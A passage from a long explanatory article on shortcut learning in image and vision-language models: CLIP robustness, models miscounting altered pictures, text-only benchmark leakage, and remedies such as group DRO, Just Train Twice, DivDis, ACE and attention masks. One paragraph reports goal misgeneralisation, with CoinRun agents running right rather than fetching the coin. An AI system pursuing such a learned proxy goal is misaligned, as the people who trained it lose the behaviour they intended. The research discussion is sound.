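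In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025), the same group removed whole styles from the training data. A CLIP model trained only on natural photographs lost much of its advantage on sketches, paintings and other renditions. The earlier filter had removed the closest matches but left plenty of other sketches in the training set. CLIP therefore seems to generalise well from some sketches to others, but much less well from photographs to sketches. This may be good enough for users as long as the training data cover the conditions in which the model has to work.

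### More than one shortcut at a time

A sketch changes an object's style, but a shortcut such as a background can mislead a model in an ordinary photograph. On CounterAnimal, CLIP models lost accuracy when animals appeared in less usual places, though larger models lost less. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026) examined the effect of size across 194 public CLIP-type models. They had 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and were trained on 13 million to 12.8 billion captioned images.

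Without further training, each model classified an image by picking the best match among captions such as "a photo of a jeep car". The researchers measured general accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars. In CelebA, the person's gender is a shortcut for hair colour, while in UrbanCars both the scene and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, are shortcuts for the type of car.

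The table gives rank correlations across the models. A value of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training images | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Larger models were better on ImageNet but hardly better on the worst group in UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83.0% and 85.0% scored 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on that group, so a high ImageNet score is not good evidence that a model will do well there. The correlation between the two accuracies depends on how the captions are worded, and rose from 0.05 to 0.19 with 80 differently worded templates.

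Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. The larger model was more accurate on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons, by 2.6 points on average, but its worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 4.2 points lower on average. This is weak evidence that greater size lowers worst-group accuracy. The 26 comparisons are all the pairs within eleven small sets of models, so many share a model, and the results vary widely. In one set, worst-group accuracy fell from 72.8% to 48.8% as the models grew, then rose to 70.0% and 78.4%. The average drop also comes entirely from the SigLIP and SigLIP2 models, which were trained on Google's WebLI images. In the other 17 comparisons, the larger model's worst-group accuracy was 1.5 points higher on average.

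The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both the scene and the object matched the car, but 0.16 when both conflicted with it. The correlation between the amount of training data and accuracy was nearly the same in the two cases, at 0.53 and 0.54. Larger models thus seem to gain mostly when the context helps, while more data seems to help in both cases.

The researchers attribute a gain of up to 25 points to careful selection of training images. Models trained on the filtered dataset DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, while those trained on an unfiltered web crawl of similar size averaged 54.1%. But the models also differ in architecture, and DFNDR-2B involves more than filtering. The researchers also compared two datasets of about a billion images drawn from the same source, one of them with filtering. Models trained on either one averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, but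 on CelebA those trained on the filtered one scored 81.1% and the others 52.7%, so the value of filtering depends on the shortcut.

### Counting the legs of a five-legged dog

Chatbots that accept images connect an image encoder, often one trained like CLIP, to a language model. This adds another possible shortcut, because the language model has learned from text that dogs have four legs and can answer how many legs a dog in a picture has without using the picture.

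In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this by altering pictures of familiar things. They added a leg to an animal or a stripe to the Adidas logo, and removed a star from a flag or a piece from a chessboard. They then asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Five leading models of early 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures. On the altered pictures, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar version. The researchers later tested GPT-5 as well. All the scores below are from 2025.

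| What the models had to judge | Average of five models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legs of animals | 2.1% | 4.8% |
| Parts of logos | 6.1% | 15.0% |
| Stars and stripes on flags | 9.3% | 25.8% |
| Chess pieces | 26.3% | 84.7% |
| Rows and columns of game boards | 2.3% | 18.2% |
| Optical illusions | 50.9% | 48.5% |
| Marks in one cell of a patterned grid | 22.4% | 18.2% |
| Average | 17.05% | 30.72% |

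The illusions raise the average because they have yes-or-no answers and half of them are unaltered. The five models averaged 11.4% on the other six tasks. More than half of GPT-5's improvement came from chess pieces, and GPT-5 still got the animals wrong about 95% of the time.

Removing the background raised the average from 17.05% to 38.14% and more than halved the share of familiar answers. For the animals, the researchers did this by cropping the picture to the legs, which removed most of the animal as well as the scenery. The gain is therefore good evidence that recognising the subject encourages the familiar answer, but it doesn't show that a savannah behind a lion does so. Cropping may also have helped by making the legs larger in the model's input, as it did in Borji's tests on ObjectNet.

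Among the models that reason before answering, accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning to about 40% and then declined, while the share of familiar answers kept falling. Vo and colleagues attribute the decline to overthinking. But the models determined how long they reasoned and may have reasoned longest about the hardest pictures, which would produce the same curve. The o3 model did not reason at all on 36.1% of the questions. A version of o4-mini that could zoom and crop used these tools on only 29.66% of questions, and its accuracy was 25.08%, compared with 23.18% for o4-mini without the tools.

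### Altered pictures in 2026

Some of the 2025 test pictures were hard for other reasons, such as having many things to count. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) kept most of the numbers small. It used 554 pairs of generated pictures that differ in one part of a familiar subject, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Each question had four possible answers. People scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones.

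In September 2026, sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%. Among the models reported individually, Google's open model Gemma-4-31B scored highest on the altered pictures, at 64.6%. Models gave the usual number in 77% of their errors, compared with about a third if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. They missed removed parts more often than added ones, giving the usual number for 64–67% of pictures with a part missing and 22–36% of those with a part added.

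The researchers switched off the models' reasoning, so these figures probably understate what the models can do. In a separate test of four open models, reasoning raised accuracy by 3.8 points on average, which closed a small part of the gap. That test did not include the closed models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, and reasoning may help them more. Telling models that some pictures might be altered raised accuracy by 4.3 points.

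Larger models did better on the altered pictures in every open family except Gemma-3. Vo and colleagues had found the opposite in 2025, when Qwen2.5-VL gave the familiar answer 67.9% of the time with 72 billion parameters and 52.6% with 7 billion. Size alone evidently doesn't determine how strongly a model prefers the familiar answer.

The effect also depends on the subject. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports GPT-5's results on original and altered images in five areas. On counting, the model was right on 93.2% of the originals but only 15.1% of the altered images, and it gave the usual answer to 84.5% of the altered ones. On industrial images, it did better on the altered versions (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%).

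### Failing to see or failing to use what is seen?

A model that answers "four" when asked how many legs a five-legged dog has may have failed to detect the fifth leg, or it may have detected the leg and still answered from what it learned about dogs. The high share of usual answers can't distinguish these explanations, because both would produce the answer "four".

A general inability to count can't explain the errors on small numbers. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) tested models on plain dots in October 2026, and all of them were almost perfect with up to four. Beyond that they differed greatly. Grok 4.20 stayed about 80% accurate only up to three dots, and Gemini 3.7 Flash up to 150. In CounterCount, accuracy on altered pictures was only 69% even when the right answer was two. But dots are easier to tell apart than overlapping ears or legs, so perception could still be part of the problem.

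Vo and colleagues generated pictures of mammals with four or five legs and trained a linear probe on the output of the image encoder in LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model. The probe classified 95.26% of the pictures correctly. The full model was right on only 49.71%, because it answered "four" for 99.43% of them. The researchers conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides that information.

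The probe may have detected the editing instead of the extra leg. An image generator had made the five-legged animals by editing four-legged ones, and image encoders record faint traces of how software has processed a picture. A probe trained on thousands of such images could learn to detect those traces. Cropping the images to the legs left the probe's accuracy at 95.98%, but cropping would not remove traces of editing. A fairer control would also put the four-legged animals through the generator a second time.

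*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) also argues that perception is not the bottleneck. Drawing eight answers from a model instead of one raised the chance of getting at least one correct answer by 15 to 22 percentage points. This is weak evidence, because more attempts also make a lucky guess more likely. A model that guesses right 10% of the time would succeed at least once in eight attempts 57% of the time.

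Interventions give somewhat better support. Alzahrani and colleagues increased 14 open models' attention to the parts they had to count, without adding any information, and accuracy on altered pictures rose by 3.3 points. The models therefore hadn't been using some of the evidence they already had. The gain is small, though, even with the best of twelve settings for each model and the relevant parts marked by hand.

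A model can give the usual answer without a cue from the wording of the question. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names such as "parrot" with "animal" and found almost no change, so seeing the parrot was enough to prompt that answer. The wording does matter in other tasks. In an example from *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026), a picture shows a girl smelling a mushroom that a woman holds up to her. Rewording the sentence about the picture without changing its meaning made "nose" a less likely word in it, and the model changed its answer from "nose" to "face" for the same picture.

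Some errors can't come from memorized text. Vo and colleagues drew new patterned grids and changed the number of marks in one cell. When models miscounted that cell, 56% of their answers matched the number that would fit the surrounding pattern. The models had never read about these grids, so they must have inferred the expected number from the picture.

### Misleading scenes

Tests of altered objects cover only one kind of misleading cue. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), a benchmark presented at the NeurIPS conference, started from questions about real images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. The researchers kept the questions where human judgment and tests on generated images both indicated that a misleading cue had caused the error. The resulting benchmark covers 124 kinds of cue, each with one real image and ten generated ones. The best of 15 models scored 37.1%. As with ImageNet-A,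 the score is low partly because the questions were chosen from a model's errors.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *MVI-Bench*, built 624 pairs of similar images with the same question. One image in each pair contains something misleading, such as a mirror, a lifelike poster, an optical illusion or a stool that looks like a mushroom. Their measure of sensitivity is

$$\frac{|A_{\text{normal}} - A_{\text{misleading}}|}{A_{\text{normal}}},$$

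where $A$ is accuracy. GPT-5-Chat, a 2025 model, scored 90% on the normal images of the illusion category and 61% on the misleading ones, which gives a sensitivity of 32%. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 86.5% to 54.8% on mirrors. Over all categories, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest sensitivity of the closed models, at 42.1%, and the open models ranged from 32.4% to 48.7%.

These drops don't all come from shortcuts. A model may fail on a mirror because it never learned how reflections work. The researchers also discarded many pairs that two small models answered correctly in both versions, which probably makes the average drop larger than it would be on an unfiltered set.

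These scores all come from 2025 models, and newer models do well on other difficult visual tasks. *AdaLoop* (October 2026) reported results on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, including jigsaws, paper folding and counting points. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6%, Gemini 4 Argon 87.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 71.3%. On a second set, designed to differ from the first, they scored 80.6%, 73.0% and 48.7%. The second set may simply be harder, so the drop doesn't prove that the models rely on shortcuts. The high scores don't rule out shortcuts either, since Sonnet 5 was almost perfect on CounterCount's ordinary pictures but wrong on more than half of the altered ones.

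### Answering without the image

A model can also do well on a visual benchmark without using the image. Researchers usually check for this with a blind test, in which they give the model only the text of each question. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) ran this test on 14 models, using a benchmark of four-option questions that combines images, sound and text. The models scored 9.2 to 22.8 points above the 25% expected from guessing when given only the text, and about 45 to 55 points above it when given all the inputs. Text alone could therefore account for roughly a third of their advantage over guessing.

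A blind test measures only what a model can already answer. It can miss regularities in the benchmark that a model would pick up from similar training questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose a way to find these before a benchmark is released:

1. Divide the test questions at random into five parts.
2. Train a language model on the questions and right answers of four parts, without the images.
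3. Test it on the fifth part.
4. Repeat until the model has answered every question without having trained on it.
5. Compare its score with the score of the same model before this training.

If the score rises, the questions and answers contain patterns that make the image partly unnecessary. The table shows the results for Qwen2-7B, a small language model, next to those from an ordinary blind test of GPT-4o. The two models' scores were calculated differently, so they are not directly comparable.

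| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B before training | Qwen2-7B after training | GPT-4o, blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and objects in videos) | 24.7% | 42.7% | 34.0%, multiple choice only |
| CV-Bench (basic visual skills) | 47.3% | 60.3% | 44.8% |
| VideoMME (general questions on videos) | 29.2% | 33.4% | 46.6% |
| MMMU (questions on academic subjects) | 34.2% | 33.6% | 52.3% |

On VSI-Bench, the text-only model gained 17.9 points. The answer to over half of its counting questions is "2", and some objects vary so little in size that a model can estimate the size of a dishwasher without seeing it. In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books were the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while a bookcase was the right answer in none of the 42 that mention one.

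MMMU has a different weakness. The small model learned almost nothing from training on its questions, but GPT-4o answered over half of them without the image, presumably from knowledge it already had. A benchmark therefore needs to be checked both by training a small model on its questions and by testing a large model without the images.

Models can learn these patterns without seeing the test. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so an improvement on the benchmark could reflect almost no improvement in vision. The researchers then removed 54% of the benchmark's questions, chosen for how predictable their answers were. The trained model's score without the video fell from 44.7% to 32.0%, and its score with the video fell from 57.1% to 48.7%. This widened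 the gap between the two scores from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while removing the same share of questions at random did not widen it.

Tests made of altered pictures also need to be checked for answers that can be guessed without the picture. In Vo and colleagues' leg-counting task, 68 of the 91 altered animals are mammals with five legs, and the question doesn't name the animal. A program that always answered "five" would score 75% without using the picture, while the five leading models of early 2025 averaged 2.1%. Adding the unaltered version of every animal to the test would halve the program's score.

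## Which remedies work, and what do they need?

When the background matches the bird in every training picture, no training procedure can determine from those pictures alone whether the label is meant to describe the bird or the background, so a remedy needs additional information. This could be a label for each background, pictures from another source, a person's answer to a well-chosen question, or an outline of the bird. The information a remedy needs determines which shortcuts it can fix and most of the effort and money it requires.

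### Labelling the shortcut

Waterbirds is an easier case, because its 240 exceptions show that the background is unreliable. Ordinary training just gives them little weight. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, changes the weighting by minimising the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\,\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

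Here $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$, and the groups are the four combinations of bird and background. Whenever the 56 waterbirds on land have the highest average loss, they alone now determine the objective.

Sagawa and colleagues train the network by keeping a weight for each group. The weights start out equal and always add up to 1. One training step works as follows:

1. Pick a group at random and draw an image from it.
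2. Compute the loss $\ell$ on that image and multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the network's parameters as in ordinary training, but multiply the adjustment by the group's weight.

Suppose $\eta$ is 0.1 and the image is a waterbird on land with a loss of 2. Its group's weight rises from 0.25 to about 0.31, and rescaling then reduces it to 0.29 and the other three groups' weights to 0.24 each. A landbird on land with a loss of 0.05 would leave the weights almost unchanged. Training takes less than 5% longer than usual.

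The new objective is not enough by itself, because a large network can fit every training image, which brings the loss close to zero in all four groups. When this happened, group DRO reached 76.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training, and both reached 41.1% on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues had to keep the network from memorising the rare images by strongly penalising large parameters or stopping training early. They also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, because networks overfit small groups more. With $C=2$, the best value they found on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

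The table shows the results after a wider search for good settings. The middle row shows a simpler method that draws equally often from each group.

| Training | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.7% | 97.0% | 47.8% | 94.9% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 88.0% | 95.1% | 83.3% | 92.9% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |

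Sampling the groups equally accounts for 24 of the 28 points gained on Waterbirds, so knowing the groups seems to matter more than the choice of algorithm. Refitting only the last layer on a small balanced set does about as well.

The main drawback is that somebody has to think of the shortcut in advance and label it in every training image. This gets harder with each additional shortcut. If two independent cues each match the label in 95% of images, both fail in only 0.25% of them, or about 12 images in a training set the size of Waterbirds.

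### Using a network's mistakes to find the exceptions

A network that has trained only briefly has mostly learned the easy cue, so the images it gets wrong are likely to be ones where that cue fails. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses this in a method that needs no background labels for the training images. The method trains an ordinary network for a limited time and collects the training images it gets wrong. It then trains a final network on a set that repeats each of those images many times.

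On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). Those 49 made up 19.1% of its errors, which implies about 257 errors in total. The final network's worst-group accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 81.1%, but average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 88.0%.

The choice of individual images hardly mattered. When Liu and colleagues replaced every image in the error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds stayed at about 86%. The method also corrects for more than the background. Waterbirds on water were over-represented among the errors too, probably because waterbirds of any kind are rare in the training set. Leaving waterbirds on water out of the error set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%. The error set could also include blurred or mislabelled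 images, which the method would repeat as often as the others.

Just Train Twice still needs some background labels to choose how long to train the first network and how often to repeat its errors. If the first network trains for too long, it memorises the exceptions and leaves no errors to repeat. Liu and colleagues chose these settings by measuring worst-group accuracy on validation images with labelled backgrounds. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. Choosing by average accuracy tended to select longer training and weaker penalties, which make memorisation easier. Two other methods that train without group labels had the same weakness.

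The validation set can be small, though. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.9% with 119 labelled images and 76.0% with half as many. Labelling 119 images takes far less work than labelling 4,795 training images, but somebody still has to know that the background is the problem.

### Is it enough to know where the images came from?

Domain generalisation methods train a model on images from several sources, called domains, and aim to make it accurate on a source that was not in the training data. They use information about which source each image came from. A hospital, for example, usually knows which machine took each X-ray, even if nobody knows which cue in the picture is misleading. Invariant risk minimisation, one such method, favours features for which the same last layer works best in every source. These methods should help if shortcuts change from source to source and the intended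 concept does not.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether such methods beat ordinary training when all get the same network, image processing and tuning effort. Its test suite, DomainBed, had seven datasets. The study held out each source in turn, tried 20 random settings per method, and repeated the whole process three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Ordinary training averaged 67.0%, and the eight alternatives averaged between 65.5% and 67.2%. On four of the datasets, ordinary training also beat the best published results, by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that a larger network, more varied alterations of the training images and careful tuning made the difference.

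They also compared three ways of choosing the settings. The results on one dataset, handwritten digits with a colour shortcut that changes between sources, show how much this can matter:

| Images used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | Invariant risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training sources | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| One training source at a time | 34.2% | 36.3% |
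| Labelled images from the test source | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Invariant risk minimisation had a large advantage only when the researchers chose the network using labelled images from the test source. The method could apparently produce a network that relied less on colour, but the researchers had no good way to identify it without those images. Just Train Twice has much the same problem when the validation images have no background labels.

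DomainBed also tested group DRO, treating each source as a group, and the method averaged only 65.5%. This is consistent with its success on Waterbirds. If backgrounds match the birds 95% of the time in every source, giving one source more weight does not emphasize the birds on mismatched backgrounds.

Later comparisons mostly agree with DomainBed. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a finding that ERM++, a better-tuned version of ordinary training, outperformed all the recent leading methods on DomainBed. ERM++'s improvements include training the last layer first and averaging the network's parameters, according to *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026). Published gains can shrink when other researchers repeat the experiment. On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from cameras at different locations, one specialised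 method had a published accuracy of 56.4%, ten points above a standard figure for ordinary training. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports reruns of both, in which the method reached 50.3% and ordinary training 49.0%.

*Gradient-Guided Annealing for Domain Generalization* (2025), however, reports an average gain of 2.4% over ordinary training on five benchmarks. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that many methods disappoint because their extra penalties raise the error on the training data, which reduces accuracy everywhere. If that is right, penalties could help when they are used only to choose among networks that already fit the training data well.

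Ordinary training is hard to beat, but in DomainBed it recognised animals at a new camera location only 47.2% of the time. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ask whether it is as good as possible or just as bad as everything else. They regard altering the training images as a way to remove features. For example, turning some pictures grey at random discourages a network from relying on colour. This takes little work and needs no labels, but it helps only if the alteration happens to disrupt the shortcut.

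### Learning both rules and asking which is right

All these methods need exceptions or differences somewhere in the labelled data. When there are none, a model can learn several rules that fit the labels, and a person can choose between them. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents one such method, DivDis, which needs unlabelled images in which the shortcut sometimes fails.

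The network has one feature extractor and two or more last layers, called heads, each of which gives its own answer. Training minimises

$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(f_i,f_j) + \lambda_2\sum_i R(f_i).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss of each head $f_i$ on the labelled images, so every head has to fit the labels. The second is the mutual information between the heads' predictions on the unlabelled images, which measures how much one head's prediction reveals about another's. The third penalizes heads that give nearly all the unlabelled images the same label.

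Rewarding two heads for disagreeing would not be enough, because one head could reverse every answer of the other while using the same feature. Their answers would then have high mutual information, since each answer determines the other. Mutual information is zero when the answers are independent.

After training, DivDis ranks the unlabelled images by how strongly the heads disagree. A person labels the top few, and the head that classifies them most accurately becomes the classifier. If one head has learned the bird and the other the background, a single labelled image of a waterbird in a forest can be enough to tell which is which. A person can also choose a head without labelling anything new, by looking at heat maps that show which part of a picture each head depends on.

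Lee and colleagues removed all the exceptions from the Waterbirds training set and used its validation images, without their labels, as the second set. DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst group, while a pair of independently trained networks reached 34.8%. With four labelled images from the second set, it did better than last-layer refitting did with 128. It also scored over 75% on the digit-and-photograph images of Shah and colleagues, where ordinary training and group DRO did no better than guessing. Each training step takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one.

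DivDis did less well on the usual version of CelebA, where its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for Just Train Twice with labelled validation groups. Conditions were also favourable for the Waterbirds result, because the validation set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that methods of this type are highly sensitive to the choice of unlabelled images.

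### HappyFaces and the mix rate

In 2022, the company Aligned AI released HappyFaces, a benchmark for this situation. Each picture shows a face, smiling or not, with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled pictures, the word always matches the expression. The unlabelled pictures include mismatches, such as a smiling face with the word "SAD", and the share of mismatches is called the mix rate. The task is to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word, without being told which unlabelled pictures are mismatches.

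The score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers over all four combinations of face and word, weighted equally. If both classifiers learn the word, they are right about the word every time and about the expression half the time, so the score is (100% + 50%)/2 = 75%. Two classifiers that get every picture with a matching face and word right and guess on the rest also score 75%. Only a score clearly above 75% is therefore evidence that a program has separated the two concepts.

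Low mix rates are the harder and more realistic case, since exceptions may be rare when a model first meets new conditions. They are a particular problem for DivDis. If two heads each give both answers equally often and disagree on a share $r$ of the unlabelled images, their mutual information in bits is

$$I = 1 + r\log_2 r + (1-r)\log_2(1-r).$$

The penalty is 0 when $r$ is 0.5 and about 0.53 when $r$ is 0.1. If the word and the expression differ in only 10% of the pictures, the correct pair of classifiers gets a larger penalty than an incorrect pair that disagrees on half of them.

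*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025, with co-authors from Aligned AI) addresses this by training the two heads to disagree on only some of the images. The user sets a lower bound on the mix rate. With 1,000 unlabelled images and a bound of 10%, ACE finds the 50 images most likely to be labelled "happy" by the first head and "sad" by the second, and the 50 most likely to be labelled the other way round. It trains the heads to give those answers confidently and leaves the other 900 alone. The correct pair of classifiers then has the lowest possible loss, provided the bound is no higher than the true mix rate.

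ACE's user needs a rough idea of the mix rate, because the best bound depends on it. Across six datasets, ACE with a bound of 10% did best when the true rate was 10% and got worse as the rate rose. With a bound of 50%, it did best at rates of 50% and above, and poorly below that. Daniels and colleagues suggest raising the bound until the loss on held-out data gets worse, but they used the right answers to help set the threshold for "worse". They also warn that the heads may learn to disagree about something unrelated to either concept.

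When the labelled data contains exceptions, using them seems to work much better than these methods. On the ordinary version of Waterbirds, Daniels and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 70.9% with ACE, 67.7% with DivDis and 51.1% with ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues reported 91.4% for group DRO.

### Is this just clustering?

One objection to HappyFaces is that it tests clustering rather than the ability to cope with new conditions. A program could sort the unlabelled pictures into four clusters and use the labelled pictures to identify the two clusters in which word and face match. It could then produce the two classifiers the benchmark requires by labelling the third cluster "happy" and the fourth "sad" in one classifier, and reversing those labels in the other.

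The objection is right about the structure of the task, although finding those four clusters among photographs of faces may be difficult. A program could just as easily sort the pictures by lighting or hairstyle, so it would have to use the labels to find the divisions that matter. The more serious problem is that the benchmark reveals the number of concepts. If three concepts always matched in training, there would be eight kinds of picture, six of them unlabeled. Each of the six could count as "happy" or "sad", which gives 64 possible rules, and two classifiers would cover very few of them.

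Cropping the picture so that one classifier gets only the face and the other only the word is also cheating. It would defeat the purpose of the benchmark, because a person would have to know the two concepts already. Such knowledge would be welcome in a real product, but Aligned AI meant HappyFaces as a toy version of a tool that would supplement ordinary engineering and monitoring in cases the engineers had not foreseen.

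The benchmark's larger purpose concerns goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system learns a goal that fits its training but pursues the wrong thing elsewhere. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of agents trained on a video game, CoinRun, where the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agents tended to ignore it and run to the right. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, just as word and expression earn the same labels in HappyFaces. The paper uses "model splintering" for the moment when such correlated features stop occurring together, and "concept extrapolation" for safely extending the intended concept beyond that point. It also gives the example of the old definition of death as the heart stopping, under which every heart transplant would count as a killing.

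The analogy is reasonable, but HappyFaces tests only a small part of the problem. Its classifiers take no actions, they retrain only once, and a person who sees a smiling face marked "SAD" can easily answer the question. Judging which of two goals an agent should have in an unfamiliar situation may be much harder.

### Showing the model where to look

People can also mark the part of each picture that should matter. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, trained networks on images with random noise everywhere except on the object:

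$$x^* = x + z\odot(1-c).$$

Here $z$ is the noise and $c$ is a mask that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, so the noise leaves the object's pixels unchanged.

Outlining objects in a million photographs by hand would be very expensive, so Singla and colleagues used the features of an adversarially trained network to locate them. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they took the five features most important to the network's predictions. Five workers looked at examples of each feature and voted on whether it belonged to the object. They judged 4,370 features to be part of the object and 630 to be something else. In 15 classes, all five features were something else. The researchers then used the regions where the accepted features were active as masks. A second survey found that 95% of the features picked out the same thing across many images.

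Training with the noise and a penalty on sensitivity to pixels outside the mask raised accuracy by 12 points on images with noisy surroundings and by 0.58 points on clean images. The 12-point gain probably overstates the benefit, because the networks had trained on the same kind of noise that the test used. A test with unfamiliar but realistic backgrounds would provide better evidence.

Masks have since reached robotics, where one model takes camera images and an instruction and produces movements. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, trained a small network to predict which regions matter for a task, such as the mug and the robot's gripper. While they fine-tune the robot model on demonstrations, they add a second loss,

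$$\left\|\frac{a}{\sum_i a_i}-\frac{w}{\sum_i w_i}\right\|_2^2,$$

where $a_i$ is the model's attention to patch $i$ of the image and $w_i$ is the mask's value there. If this loss would push the parameters against the direction that improves the movements, they remove the conflicting part of the push. The finished robot model runs without the mask network.

They tested four robot models on eight simulated tasks, first in familiar scenes and then with three to five irrelevant objects on the tabletop. They also tested one of the models, π0.5, on five tasks with a real robot arm. The table gives π0.5's average success rates.

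| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, familiar scenes | 83% | 88% |
| Simulation, with distractions | 41% | 71% |
| Real robot, familiar scenes | 60% | 69% |
| Real robot, with distractions | 27% | 53% |

The last row corresponds to 40 and 80 successes in 150 attempts, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Sun and colleagues also found that the overlap between the model's attention and human-drawn masks rose from 0.17 to 0.93 in familiar simulated scenes. This is weaker evidence, because the training rewarded this overlap, and attention to an object does not prove that the model bases its movements on it. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning also does not rule out that adding random objects to the training scenes might have worked too. The distractions were mostly extra objects, so the method remains largely untested under new lighting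 or camera angles.

Deciding what belongs in a mask can be hard. Singla and colleagues found one feature, probably a mountain, that is part of the concept "volcano" but is a shortcut for "alpine ibex". They also point out that a flame is good evidence of a matchstick when its glare hides the stick. Sun and colleagues expect their method to fail when the relevant regions are ambiguous or mostly hidden.

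### Costs and blind spots

The table compares what the methods need. Its Waterbirds scores can't be used to rank the methods, because they come from different papers and DivDis was tested on a harder version with no exceptions in the training set.

| Method | What people have to supply | Waterbirds, worst group | Shortcuts it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Background labels for all training and validation images | 91.4% | Any that nobody labelled |
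| Just Train Twice | Background labels for validation images only | 86.7% | Any without exceptions in training |
| DivDis | Unlabelled images with exceptions, and 16 new labels | 82.4% | Any that also hold in the unlabelled images |
| Training with masks | Masks, or a network that predicts them | – | Any on the object itself, such as its texture |

None of these methods is designed to remove non-robust features. Adversarial training does that, but it can increase a network's reliance on backgrounds.

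Most remedies also depend on someone suspecting the right shortcut. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) introduces BEE, a method that finds candidate shortcuts without needing images in which the shortcut fails. It uses a model such as CLIP, which represents pictures and words in the same space. BEE sets each class's initial weights in a linear classifier to the representation of the class's name, then trains the classifier on the labelled images. If the weights for "fire truck" end up unusually close to the representation of a phrase that doesn't describe any class, such as "firemen", that phrase is a likely shortcut.

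To check this example, Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures from each of two captions and showed them to a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet. The model recognised the bird in every picture made from "a photo of a peafowl". When the caption was "firemen and a peafowl", it recognised the bird in 5.3% of pictures and labelled 93.4% "fire truck". The image generator may have added a fire engine to some of these pictures, so people would need to check the pictures before relying on the exact figures.

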